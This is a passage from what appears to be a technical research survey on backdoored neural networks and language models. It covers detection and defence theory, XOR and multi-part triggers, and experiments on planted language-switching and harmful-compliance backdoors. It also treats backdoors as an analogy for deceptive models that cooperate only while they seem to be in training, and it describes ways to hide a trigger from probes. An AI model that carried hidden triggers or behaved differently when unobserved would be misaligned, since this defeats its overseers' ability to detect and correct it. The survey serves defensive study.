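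Christiano and colleagues prove that, if the defender has unlimited computing time, the best achievable confidence is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\cdot\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. For a class of VC dimension $d$, their proof places the best confidence between $1-15d\varepsilon$ and $1-\tfrac12(d-1)\varepsilon$, or at one half where these fall below it.

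Suppose a class has $d=1001$ and $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand. The attacker finds 1,001 points that the class shatters, makes 1,000 of them equally likely, and labels each with a coin toss. After the trigger is drawn, the attacker flips its label. The class shatters the points, so it contains a function with these new labels. The labels are still uniformly random after the flip, so the defender can only guess and wins half the time.

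Now let $\varepsilon$ be one in a million. The defender draws 200,000 random inputs and labels them with the suspect function. The probability that the attacker has altered any of them is at most 20%. The defender then predicts the label of the given input from these examples alone, using a method by David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth. Its error rate is at most $d$ divided by one more than the number of examples, here about 0.5%. The defender repeats this a few thousand times with fresh examples, takes a majority vote, and rejects if the vote disagrees with the function's own answer. Voting makes the 20% risk harmless, because most of the sets of examples will almost certainly contain no altered inputs. The defender wins with probability at least 98.5%.

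The attack fails here because a function that differs from an ordinary member of the class on so few inputs must be unusual, and relearning it from samples removes the unusual behaviour. Christiano and colleagues adapted this method from earlier work on poisoned training data. They also analyse a defence without relearning, in which the defender picks a random function $h$ from the class with probability proportional to $e^{-m|h-f'|}$. Here $|h-f'|$ is the fraction of inputs on which $h$ and the suspect function $f'$ disagree, and $m$ is about $1/\varepsilon$, so functions close to $f'$ are more likely to be picked. The defender rejects the given input if $h$ and $f'$ disagree on it. Changing a function on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs barely changes these probabilities, so the attacker has little influence on which $h$ is picked. The guarantee is weaker by a logarithmic factor, but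 Christiano and colleagues think this approach is more promising for real models because a defender could approximate it by randomly perturbing the given model's weights.

The theorem alone guarantees little for large networks. If a language model with 7 billion weights had a VC dimension of 7 billion, the lower bound would exceed one half only for $\varepsilon$ below about one in 200 billion. ARC notes that VC bounds are notoriously weak for neural networks, which learn from far fewer examples than the bounds suggest, and that a learning-based defence would benefit from this too.

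### Efficient learning gives efficient defence

The prediction method above takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time defender wins with confidence $1-\delta$ whenever $\varepsilon$ is smaller than some inverse polynomial in $n$ and $1/\delta$.

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is the standard definition of efficient learning. A class is efficiently PAC learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can take random labelled examples of any function in the class and, with high probability, return a function that agrees with the original on nearly all inputs. The algorithm must work for every distribution of inputs. Any such algorithm can replace the slow prediction method in the majority vote, so every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable.

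The converse is false, at least if the functions may consult a huge shared table of random bits. A counterexample is a set of $2^n$ functions whose values are all independent coin tosses. Nobody can learn one of them efficiently from examples, because the values already seen give no information about the rest. But any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an $f^*$ close to $f$, and a defender who always accepts wins. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example is contrived and conjecture that a version with efficiently computable functions exists.

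### Decision trees

Their more natural example is the decision tree, a flowchart that checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf containing the answer. Suppose all inputs are equally likely and the tree has at most $s$ leaves. The defender follows the input's path, counts the number $k$ of different bits checked along it, and rejects the input if $k$ is large enough that $2^{-k}\le\delta/s$.

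With $s=1000$ and $\delta=0.01$, this means rejecting any path that reads 17 or more bits. A leaf reached after reading $k$ bits receives a fraction $2^{-k}$ of all inputs, so the leaves reached after 17 or more bits together receive less than 1%. A random input to an honest tree therefore almost always takes a shorter path.

The same goes for the path of $x^*$ in the original tree, since the attacker chose that tree before the draw. The two trees give different outputs on $x^*$, so they also do on every input that reaches the same leaf as $x^*$ in both trees. If the two paths test $k$ and $k^*$ bits, these inputs make up at least $2^{-(k+k^*)}$ of the total, and that fraction can't exceed $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ below $10^{-10}$, the paths must test at least 34 bits between them. The path in the original tree tests at most 16, so the path in the backdoored tree must test at least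 18, and the defender rejects.

This takes as long as evaluating the tree once and uses no examples. Learning would take many examples, and as far as Christiano and colleagues know, it is an open question whether anyone can efficiently learn small decision trees from uniformly random examples. They call this kind of defence mechanistic because it looks at how the function arrived at its answer.

One might hope to extend the idea to other computations by looking for internal values that are unusual on the given input. Thomas Read found an obstacle, which Christiano and colleagues include. Let the original function be $f(x)=x_n\wedge x_{n-1}$, and let $f^*$ compute a running value

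$$v_1=x_1,\qquad v_k=(v_{k-1}\vee(x_n\wedge x_k))\wedge x_k\quad\text{for } k=2,\dots,n-1,$$

and output $v_{n-1}$. If $x_n=1$, each $v_k$ from the second on equals $x_k$, and $f^*$ agrees with $f$. If $x_n=0$, then $v_k$ is 1 only when the first $k$ bits are all 1. The two functions therefore disagree on a single input, the one with $n-1$ ones followed by a zero. The obvious way to write this backdoor has a wire that is 1 only if the first $n-1$ bits are all 1, which would serve as an accept bit. In Read's version, every gate receives every possible combination of inputs at least one time in eight, so no single gate ever does anything unusual.

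A linear probe, which tests whether the activation's component along some direction exceeds a threshold, can still catch this backdoor, though this is an inference and not a result from the paper. The difference $v_{n-2}-x_n$ equals 1 only when $x_n=0$ and the first $n-2$ bits are all 1. With $n=20$, that happens on about one input in 500,000, and the trigger is one of those inputs. A defender who examined pairs of values would notice it if the network kept $x_n$ available at that point, as a residual stream might.

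### Obfuscated circuits

Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, assuming that one-way functions and the indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) of the previous section exist. The proof also uses a puncturable pseudorandom function. An ordinary pseudorandom function is a program $C_K$ with a secret key $K$, whose outputs look like coin tosses to anyone without the key. If the function is puncturable, the holder of $K$ can also make a punctured key for any input $x^*$. Someone who has only the punctured key can compute the function at every other input but can't distinguish its output at $x^*$ from a coin toss.

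The attacker makes all inputs equally likely and sets the original function to $f=iO(C_K)$, where $K$ is random and the output is a single bit. Once the draw has determined $x^*$, the attacker writes a program that returns a stored bit, the opposite of $C_K(x^*)$, on $x^*$ and uses the punctured key on every other input. Obfuscating this program gives $f^*$, which differs from $f$ on one input out of $2^n$.

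The proof uses a third program, which is the same as the backdoored one but stores the correct bit. It computes the same function as $C_K$, so by iO its obfuscated version is indistinguishable from $f$, with padding to make the sizes equal. The obfuscated version is also indistinguishable from $f^*$, because the underlying programs differ only in the stored bit. Anyone who could tell these two apart could judge whether a given bit is the true output at $x^*$ while holding only the punctured key, and puncturing makes that infeasible. So $f$ and $f^*$ are indistinguishable even to a defender who has $x^*$. Since $x^*$ was a random input, it looks no different from the ordinary input in the honest case.

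The obstacle is purely computational. A class whose members can be written down in a million bits has VC dimension at most a million, so with $n=100$ the slow majority-vote method would fail with probability about $10^{-23}$.

### What the game implies for directions

Christiano and colleagues do not discuss linear mediation, but their theorem has consequences for it. Suppose an efficient procedure takes the weights and some clean inputs, and returns a direction and a threshold. A defender could reject every input whose activation has a component above the threshold. If this flags triggers with probability $a$ and ordinary inputs with probability $b$, the defender wins with probability

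$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12(a-b).$$

A probe that catches 60% of triggers and raises false alarms on 10% of ordinary inputs would classify 75% of inputs correctly if the two kinds were equally likely. For the obfuscated circuits, the theorem implies that the gap between the catch rate $a$ and the false alarm rate $b$ is negligible, so no such probe exists, linear or nonlinear.

Suppose a defender could efficiently find an edit, such as an ablation, that restores the honest answer on the trigger and rarely changes the answer on ordinary inputs. The defender could then recognise the trigger by comparing the model's answers before and after the edit. In this class, removing the backdoor is therefore as hard as recognising its trigger.

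These consequences concern the search for a direction, and do not show that none exists. One always exists at the input. If we write bits as 1 and −1, the dot product of $x^*$ with itself is $n$, and with any other input it is at most $n-2$, so a threshold of $n-1$ along the direction of $x^*$ separates the trigger from everything else. The defender can write down the corresponding direction for any input that arrives, but cannot efficiently tell whether the function treats that input specially. Whether a mediating direction exists deeper in the obfuscated network remains open, as it does for the construction of Kalavasis and colleagues.

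The game also leaves out a defender who already holds several known triggers, although most experiments on language models assume one. The obfuscated function here has only one trigger, so the defender could not collect others. When many triggers share a pattern, known ones can help the defender a great deal, and Kaneko proves that they are enough to reconstruct the verifier if the attacker installed it only through poisoned labels.

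### Backdoors as a model of deception

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors because they worry that a deceptive model might cooperate only while it appeared to be in training, as in the RSA-2048 example. In their analogy, $\mathcal{D}$ is the training distribution, $f$ is a fully cooperative model, $f^*$ is a deceptive one, and $x^*$ is an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating. Dynamic detection suits this case because developers can monitor a model while it runs.

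At first sight, the unlimited-time theorem is good news, because the defender wins when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with one over the VC dimension. ARC argues that this is a reasonable assumption. If $\varepsilon$ were large by comparison, the deceptive model would misbehave often enough during training for training to correct it.

ARC nevertheless doubts that the defence would transfer to deceptive models. The majority vote works by sampling inputs that are unlikely to include a random trigger, whereas a deceptive model's trigger would depend on its own reasoning about whether it was in training. Fresh models trained on the suspect model's answers might also become deceptive, for the same reasons it did. Other ways of favouring "normal" functions have a similar problem, because they might favour deception.

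Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce an obfuscated punctured function, but much more likely to produce a model that is obfuscated in an informal sense. They think developers may still have a way out, because they can observe the training process. In the obfuscated game, a defender who had the original key $K$ would win easily by computing $C_K(x^*)$ and comparing it with the output of the function they were given. Hilton (2024), in a talk also called *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, therefore suggested that researchers who study model internals should look at the training data and at the model during training, to see when a backdoor is inserted. ARC proposes variants of the game that would capture this, such as letting the defender see a record of the attacker's computation. In another variant, the attacker could choose any trigger that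 meets a condition, where checking the condition takes a lot of computation.

The analogy is weakest on the point that matters most for the positive results, because nothing in training corresponds to the random draw of the trigger. Christiano and colleagues put more hope in mechanistic defences, which might detect the part of a model that concludes it is in training, but they acknowledge having few examples.

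### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without being able to tell whether the model has one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Their idea comes from 1980s work on self-correcting programs. Suppose a program $P$ adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $37+45$, we can pick a random number, say 80, and use $P$ to compute $37+80$, which is 17 modulo 100, and $45-80$, which is 65. Adding these with $P$ gives 82, the right answer, without running $P$ on $37+45$. All three calls succeed about 61% of the time, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

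A defender can treat a suspect model in the same way, needing only to query it and assuming nothing about how it works. This approach has two requirements.

- The model must be accurate on average. The defender can check this with a modest number of labelled samples.
- The true relationship between inputs and labels must have a known kind of structure, and the inputs must follow a known distribution, which is uniform in all the main results. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues regard this as the one real security assumption. The attacker controls the model, but nature determines the data.

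Given these, a successful defence produces nearly the same answers whichever accurate model the attacker supplied. Planting a backdoor means choosing one accurate model over another, so the backdoor has almost no effect on those answers.

When the labels are close to a linear function of $n$ real-valued inputs, the defender can label a point $x^*$ by querying the model at two random points on a line through $x^*$ and extending the straight line through the two answers to $x^*$. Each point, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over the domain, so the model is probably right about it. An attacker who corrupted most such points would ruin the model's accuracy. Repeating this and taking the median removes the occasional bad answer. The number of queries does not depend on $n$. The defender needs no labelled samples beyond those for the accuracy check, whereas fitting a linear function from scratch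 takes at least on the order of $n$ samples.

This works even if the attacker has corrupted every answer near $x^*$, which would defeat averaging over noisy copies of the input. However, it loses precision by a factor of about $n$. In a 100-dimensional ball, more than 99% of the volume lies beyond 95% of the radius, so if $x^*$ is at the centre, both random points are nearly always close to the edge, and often close to each other. With points at distances 0.97 and 0.99, an error of 0.01 in each answer can become an error of 0.98 at the centre, so the attacker can shift the result by up to that much. If any noise in the true labels is benign, an improved version uses labelled samples to cancel the attacker's bias and reduces the loss to a factor of about $n^{9/10}$.

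If the labels are close to a polynomial of degree $d$, the defender queries the model at $d+1$ points on the line and fits a polynomial to the answers. This can magnify the model's errors by a factor of roughly $(nd^2)^d$, so with $n=100$ inputs and $d=2$, the model's errors would have to be about 160,000 times smaller than the error the defender is willing to accept.

The third kind of structure applies to inputs made of $n$ values of 1 or −1. Every function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the coordinates. A function is Fourier-heavy if every nonzero weight has absolute value at least $\tau$. Decision trees of limited depth are examples. Suppose $\tau=0.3$, and both the model and some Fourier-heavy function disagree with the true labels on at most one input in 1,600. No weight can then differ between the two by more than 0.1, so in the model, the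 Fourier-heavy function's parities have weights of at least 0.2 in absolute value, and all other parities have weights of at most 0.1. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm finds the large weights efficiently by querying the model. The defender keeps only the list of parities, which is the same for every sufficiently accurate model, and estimates the weights again from trustworthy samples. The result is a new model on which the attacker has had practically no influence.

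"Linear" has a different meaning here than in "linear mediation". These methods require the true labels to be simple and do not use activations, so they would work equally well on a network with no mediating direction.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare their setting with that of Christiano and colleagues, who let the attacker choose the distribution but draw the trigger at random. In *Oblivious Defense*, nature supplies the distribution and the attacker may choose the trigger $x^*$. The defender in Christiano and colleagues' game must work out exactly what the original function would have output, whereas a cleaned model in *Oblivious Defense* only has to be accurate on average and free of the attacker's influence.

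Cleaning a model can take less work than training a new one only under some assumption about the data. If the true labels were independent coin tosses, querying the model about one input would reveal nothing about any other, and the defender might as well collect labelled samples and train a new model. The obfuscated pseudorandom functions lead to a similar conclusion for a defender who can read the whole model.

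## Triggers that depend on a combination of features

A backdoor can have a complicated condition without using cryptography. For example, it could fire only when a request mentions both a certain company and a certain programming language, or only when it mentions exactly one of them. As with the signature check, one layer can compute either condition and pass the result on as a single number. Removing one direction could therefore stop the backdoor, even though neither condition is a weighted sum of the two cues.

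### AND and XOR

Let $a=1$ if the company appears in the request and 0 otherwise, and define $b$ the same way for the programming language. Suppose an activation stores $a$ and $b$ along two perpendicular directions. The condition that both cues appear is the logical AND of $a$ and $b$. It is linearly separable, meaning that a linear threshold can detect it, because $a+b$ exceeds 1.5 only when both are 1.

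A trigger that fires when exactly one of two cues is present is an XOR, and no linear threshold on the cues can compute it. Suppose $w_1a+w_2b>t$ held if and only if exactly one cue was present. An input with no cues must not exceed the threshold, so $t\ge 0$. Each cue alone must exceed it, so $w_1>t$ and $w_2>t$. Then $w_1+w_2>2t\ge t$, so both cues together also exceed the threshold, which contradicts the assumption. A linear threshold can get at most three of the four cases right.

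A linear probe detects an AND of cues less reliably as the number of cues grows. Suppose the probe sums the cues' contributions, and each cue that is present contributes 1 on average, with independent random variation of standard deviation 0.2. With two cues, a threshold of 1.5 misses about 4% of triggers. With ten cues, a threshold of 9.5 misses about 20% of triggers and wrongly accepts about 20% of inputs that contain nine cues. In a language model, the cues also sit on different tokens, so a probe on one token can detect only part of the condition until attention brings the cues together.

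### A network that computes XOR

Two ReLU units are enough to compute XOR:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1),\qquad y=h_1-2h_2.$$

The first unit counts the cues and the second computes their AND. Suppose the backdoor fires when $y$ exceeds one half.

| $(a,b)$ | $(h_1,h_2)$ | $y$ | $y$ after ablating $(0,1)$ | $y$ after ablating $(1,-2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
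| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The difference of means is zero before this layer because the triggered inputs, (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the clean inputs, (0, 0) and (1, 1), both average (0.5, 0.5).

After the ReLUs, the triggered average is (1, 0) and the clean average is (1, 0.5), so the difference of means is (0, −0.5). Ablating this direction deletes $h_2$, which turns the condition from XOR into OR. The backdoor still fires when either cue appears alone, and it now also fires when both are present, so the model is worse than before.

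This layer does have a mediating direction, the readout direction $(1,-2)$, along which the next step reads the answer. Ablating it changes a triggered activation from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.4), so $y$ becomes $0.8-2\cdot 0.4=0$. Ablation leaves the clean activations (0, 0) and (2, 1) unchanged because they have no component along this direction. Adding (0.2, −0.4) raises $y$ by 1 on every input, which makes the clean inputs fire. The readout direction therefore passes both tests, but the usual estimate does not find it.

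This result would be as trivial as ablating the output if the network ended at $y$. It is interesting when later layers use $y$, for example to determine whether the model writes ordinary code or inserts a secret key. One layer later, $y$ is represented separately as an accept bit. It is 1 on triggers and 0 on clean inputs, so the difference of means and the readout direction point the same way.

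In a transformer, that can happen within a single MLP, which multiplies its units by an output matrix before adding the result to the residual stream. If the matrix writes $h_1$ along a vector $w$ and $h_2$ along $-2w$, the stream receives $yw$, and the difference of means there is $w$. The disagreement would persist in the stream only if the MLP wrote the two units along separate directions and a later layer combined them.

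### How much depends on the clean inputs

The estimate failed in the hidden layer because half of the clean inputs contained both cues. A set of ordinary prompts would probably include few or no inputs with both cues. If no clean input contains either cue, the clean average is (0, 0) and the difference of means is (1, 0). Ablating that direction leaves $y=-2h_2$, which is never positive, so the backdoor stops. If two fifths of the clean inputs contain both cues, the difference of means is (0.2, −0.4), which lies along the readout direction.

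Whether the usual difference-of-means estimate works can also depend on how the network computes the function. XOR equals $|a-b|$, so a network can compute it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$. Both clean inputs then give the activations (0, 0), while the triggers give (1, 0) and (0, 1). The difference of means is (0.5, 0.5), which points along the readout direction, so the estimate works for this network.

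Ablation can stop the XOR backdoor even when applied before the layer that computes the XOR. The first network uses only the sum $a+b$, so removing the direction $(1,1)$ from its input sets the sum and the output to 0. However, adding $(0.5, 0.5)$ makes an input with no cues fire but not an input with both, because the direction encodes the number of cues and the network has not yet computed the XOR. Removing the direction would also damage anything else the model uses the cues for, such as answering in the right programming language.

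A nonlinear condition therefore limits probes placed early much more than mediation placed late.

### XORs that a model computes without needing them

The toy network needed a separate unit for AND to compute XOR, since $a\oplus b=a+b-2(a\wedge b)$. A language model might do this for many pairs of features at once. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, tried to refute Rohin Shah's suggestion that when a model represents two features linearly, it also represents their XOR linearly, even if it has no obvious use for the XOR. Marks expected this to be false because XOR requires both extra computation and an extra direction, but the experiments supported Shah.

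The strongest argument against the claim is that there are too many XORs to represent. With $N$ features there are $2^N-N-1$ XORs of two or more of them, which is over a billion for 30 features, and no model could set aside capacity for them all. But models may compute some XORs by accident. In the discussion under Marks's post, a commenter pointed out that neurons often respond to several features. A neuron that responds to both $a$ and $b$ may already be close to saturation because of $b$ when $a$ appears, so the model represents $a$ slightly differently depending on $b$. A linear probe can use any such dependence to read the XOR, unless the dependence is itself a weighted sum of $a$ and $b$.

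If this is common, a backdoor with an XOR condition could use a direction the model already has. The finding also makes directions harder to identify. When every prompt in a dataset lacks $b$, $a$ and $a\oplus b$ have the same value, so a difference of means cannot separate them. An experimenter could obtain a direction that mixes the two and discover the mistake only on prompts that contain $b$.

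A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes this point about computation in general, and this is why researchers test a candidate direction by ablation.

### Many conditions in few neurons

Superposition stores more features than there are dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. This works when few features are active at a time. Computing new features from the stored ones is more demanding. For example, a network with one neuron for the AND of each pair of 1,000 cues would need 499,500 neurons.

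Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, prove that about $m^{2/3}$ neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors, suffice to compute the AND of every pair of $m$ cues if only a few cues are present at once. For 1,000 cues, $m^{2/3}$ is 100. Each neuron takes a random subset of the cues as input and responds when at least two of them are present. The next layer reads the AND of a pair by averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both cues.

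In a backdoor built this way, no single neuron would encode whether the trigger is present, so forcing neurons to fire one at a time would reveal little. But an average over a fixed set of neurons is a dot product with a fixed vector, so a direction would still encode it. The difference of means should find that direction, because the neurons respond to pairs and mostly ignore single cues. This is an inference from the construction, and ablating the direction would have side effects, since every neuron is also used for other pairs.

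*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves lower bounds on the number of neurons a network needs to compute many ANDs in parallel. Computing takes exponentially more neurons than storing, since a network can store $m$ features with as few as about $\log m$ neurons.

The theory describes possible networks, but trained networks may work differently. The constructions rely on sparse weights to limit the interference each neuron receives, whereas *Compressed Computation* (2025) found dense circuits in a toy model trained on the all-pairs AND problem. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the solutions small trained models find depend on their architecture and loss. Nobody has shown which of these designs, if any, a language model uses for a planted trigger.

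### When no single value holds the answer

Twenty later neurons might each check for both cues and produce part of the hidden behaviour, without the network ever computing a single accept bit that could be removed. The cues' own directions still mediate the backdoor in this case. Ablating the direction for $a$ prevents every one of those ANDs from being true, which disables the backdoor. The ablation is not precise, though, because it also stops the model from using $a$ for legitimate purposes.

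A designer could also mask the accept bit $v$ with an unrelated bit $c$ that equals 1 on half of the triggered inputs and half of the clean ones. The network stores $c$ along one direction and $v\oplus c$ along another, and a later layer recombines them. The stored pair is (0, 1) or (1, 0) on triggers and (0, 0) or (1, 1) on clean inputs. These are the inputs of the XOR network, so the difference of means is zero. Ablating both directions would set the pair to (0, 0) and switch the backdoor off, but a defender would have to find the two directions without using the difference of means. Someone editing weights by hand could build such a mask, but there is no evident reason why training would produce one, since storing $v$ directly is simpler.

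Copies of the verdict are less of an obstacle as long as they agree, as in the tripled signature backdoor.

### Answers on a circle

A feature may also need more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude would be reducible because each can vary without the other, while a point on a circle is irreducible because its two coordinates constrain each other.

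Engels and colleagues searched for such features with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions and examined the space each group spanned. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, days of the week and months lay around circles in calendar order.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly. For each question, they moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this redirected the answer almost as well as replacing the whole activation.

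The difference of means, the usual estimate of a trigger's direction, could fail when a model stores a feature on a circle. For example, a backdoor might fire in January and July in a model that stores months only as twelve evenly spaced points on a circle. The two trigger months are opposite each other, so their average is the centre. The other ten months also average to the centre, so the difference of means is zero. Ablating the January–July axis would still stop a later layer from recognising either month, but no fixed step along the axis triggers the backdoor from every starting point. A step towards January that works from April would leave August near the middle of the axis.

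This kind of nonlinearity is compatible with linear mediation as defined here, because a circle lies in a plane, and ablating a plane is an ordinary two-dimensional ablation. Engels and colleagues agree that their features are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace.

The weekday circle may also be less continuous than it looks. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activations in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B around the circle at constant speed. The model's predictions barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases like "very late on Monday" shift the activation towards the next day, which suggested that positions between days represent times. Gupta and colleagues found that clock times shifted it by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees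 apart. Phrases like "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted. In natural text, the activations clustered at the seven days, with empty gaps between them.

Seven separate states suit a yes-or-no verdict better than a continuous ring does. They also affect the addition test, because if activations near a state tolerate small changes, adding a short vector may do nothing while adding a longer one pushes the model into another state. An experimenter who tries only one length could wrongly conclude that a direction is not sufficient.

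### Experiments on triggers with several parts

No published experiment seems to have taken a language model whose trigger requires several conditions, estimated the trigger's own direction from complete and incomplete triggers, and ablated that direction, though some recent work comes close. Kim and colleagues tested two trigger designs, but neither requires several cues together.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pre-training. Three Latin words, nine tokens in total, make the model switch from English to French. The trigger works 98.9% of the time in the original word order and at least 96% of the time in four of the five other word orders. Reversing the words lowers the rate to 69.8%. Shuffling the nine tokens across word boundaries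 breaks the trigger.

Kulumba and colleagues infer that attention in layers 3 to 7 of 32 first assembles each word and then adds the words' contributions at the trigger's last token. Adding contributions and then applying a threshold is the linear way to compute AND. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied similar triggers in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters and found that the trigger's representation forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network. Both results are consistent with the model computing the condition early and carrying it forward.

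To test whether the rest of the network depends on this one token, Kulumba and colleagues replaced its activation with one from a run in which they had overwritten the trigger. Doing this at any single layer removed around 95% or more of the switch to French. So the backdoor passes through a single token position, but the experiment does not show that it occupies one direction there, because the replacement changed all 4,096 dimensions of the activation. Replacing all of them could also make the model's text incoherent.

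Probes trained to tell French from English classified the triggered activations as English through layers 17 to 26, even though the signal was present, so a defender looking for signs of French would have missed it. Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as perpendicular to the French direction, but they also report that this direction is poorly defined in those layers. A difference of means between triggered and untriggered prompts would test for the signal more directly, because it does not assume that the signal resembles French.

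*LLM Forensics* (2026) comes closer to a direction test. It uses sparse autoencoders to find features associated with a planted language-switching trigger. Zeroing sets of these features suppressed the switch, and adding a feature's vector to prompts without the trigger induced it. These experiments test both necessity and sufficiency, but zeroing removes only the contributions of a set of learned features, not the activation's whole component along each feature's direction.

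The attack that most clearly requires a conjunction appears in *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a defence. They trained backdoors into small add-on modules for three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In one attack, the model complied with harmful requests only if three separate phrases all appeared. The defence adds a refusal direction, with a correction for the add-on module, in the last eight layers, without looking for the trigger.

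| Model | Three phrases together: ASR before → after | Single fixed trigger: ASR before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 82.8% → 46.4% | 71.7% → 22.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.8% → 31.3% | 68.7% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 81.8% → 57.6% | 82.8% → 51.5% |

The conjunction was harder to suppress in two of the models and slightly easier in the third, so the results don't clearly show that combining phrases protects a backdoor. They also aren't direct evidence about mediation, because strengthening refusal can block a harmful answer wherever the network represents whether the trigger is present, and a partial effect may only mean that the added vector was too weak.

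A direct test would need to include incomplete triggers among the clean prompts. If all the clean prompts are ordinary text, the difference of means may capture the presence of any one phrase, and ablating that direction would stop the backdoor whether or not the model stores the conjunction. Kaneko included such near misses in experiments on triggers made of up to ten strings, but measured how easily a model learns the condition and did not examine directions.

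## Why gradient descent struggles to learn secret parities

A network may be able to represent a condition but never learn it. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proves that a hidden layer of $3d/2$ ReLU units can compute the parity of any subset of $d$ bits. In the paper's experiments, a layer almost seven times that wide was trained on the parity of a random subset. At around 30 bits, it did no better than guessing after any reasonable amount of training. The training data contained more than enough information to identify the subset, but the gradients contained hardly any of it.

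### The first gradient step

Take a single neuron with weights $w$ and output $\sigma(w\cdot x)$. Its input $x$ consists of $n$ independent fair bits, each 1 or −1. The label $f(x)$ is 1 if the input meets the condition and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the loss is $-f(x)\,\sigma(w\cdot x)$, which is low when the output agrees with the label. A gradient step of size $\eta$ then changes the weights by

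$$\Delta w=\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,x\big].$$

For a ReLU, $\sigma'$ is 1 when $w\cdot x$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. So the step averages $f(x)\,x$, replacing it with zero for inputs that leave the neuron inactive.

Suppose first that the condition depends on one bit, so $f(x)=x_1$. The first coordinate of the average is $\mathbb{E}[x_1^2\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)]$, which is the probability that the neuron is active, or one half. Any other coordinate $j$ is $\mathbb{E}[x_1x_j\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)]$. Flipping every bit of an input leaves $x_1x_j$ unchanged but switches the neuron on or off, so this coordinate equals $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[x_1x_j]=0$. The step is therefore $\eta\cdot(\tfrac12,0,\dots,0)$ for almost any starting weights.

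In a layer of many neurons, each neuron's input weights move along this same axis by an amount proportional to its output weight. The change to the weight matrix therefore has rank one, so it responds to only one direction in the input and changes the output along only one direction.

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, prove a more general version for two-layer networks with random initial weights and normally distributed inputs. When the numbers of examples, inputs and neurons are all large and comparable, the first gradient of the first layer is almost exactly a rank-one matrix, with a relative error that shrinks roughly like one over the square root of the number of examples. The first gradient step therefore adds to the layer's weights a component along the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. If the labels are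 1 and −1 in equal numbers, this sum is proportional to the difference between the mean inputs of the two classes. An experimenter looking for a mediating direction would later compute this same difference of means, although Ba and colleagues do not make this connection.

This gives a theoretical reason to expect a single direction when a trigger is one simple feature. But the rank-one term stands out from the random initial weights only if the learning rate exceeds a threshold, and it captures only the linear part of the target function. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) finds that the gradient can have rank two when the inputs vary much more along one direction than the others.

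Later steps can add further directions. Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, analysed a second step and simulated it on a target with no linear part, $z^3-3z$, where $z$ is the input's component along a hidden direction. The simulation used 14,000 input dimensions, 20,000 neurons and 40,000 examples. The first step added one prominent direction to the weights, unrelated to the hidden one. A second step on the same examples added another, which aligned with the hidden direction. When the second step used fresh examples, nothing aligned with it.

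A poisoned fine-tuning run takes many steps and starts from pretrained weights, so none of these theorems applies to it directly.

### How weak the signal from a parity is

Now let the label be the parity of $k$ secret bits out of $n$, written as the product of the bits in a set $S$. For a bit $i$ in $S$, the factor $x_i$ in the gradient cancels the $x_i$ in the label, leaving the correlation between $\sigma'(w\cdot x)$ and the product of the other $k-1$ secret bits. For a bit outside $S$, nothing cancels, so the correlation is between $\sigma'(w\cdot x)$ and a product of $k+1$ bits, namely $x_i$ and the $k$ secret bits.

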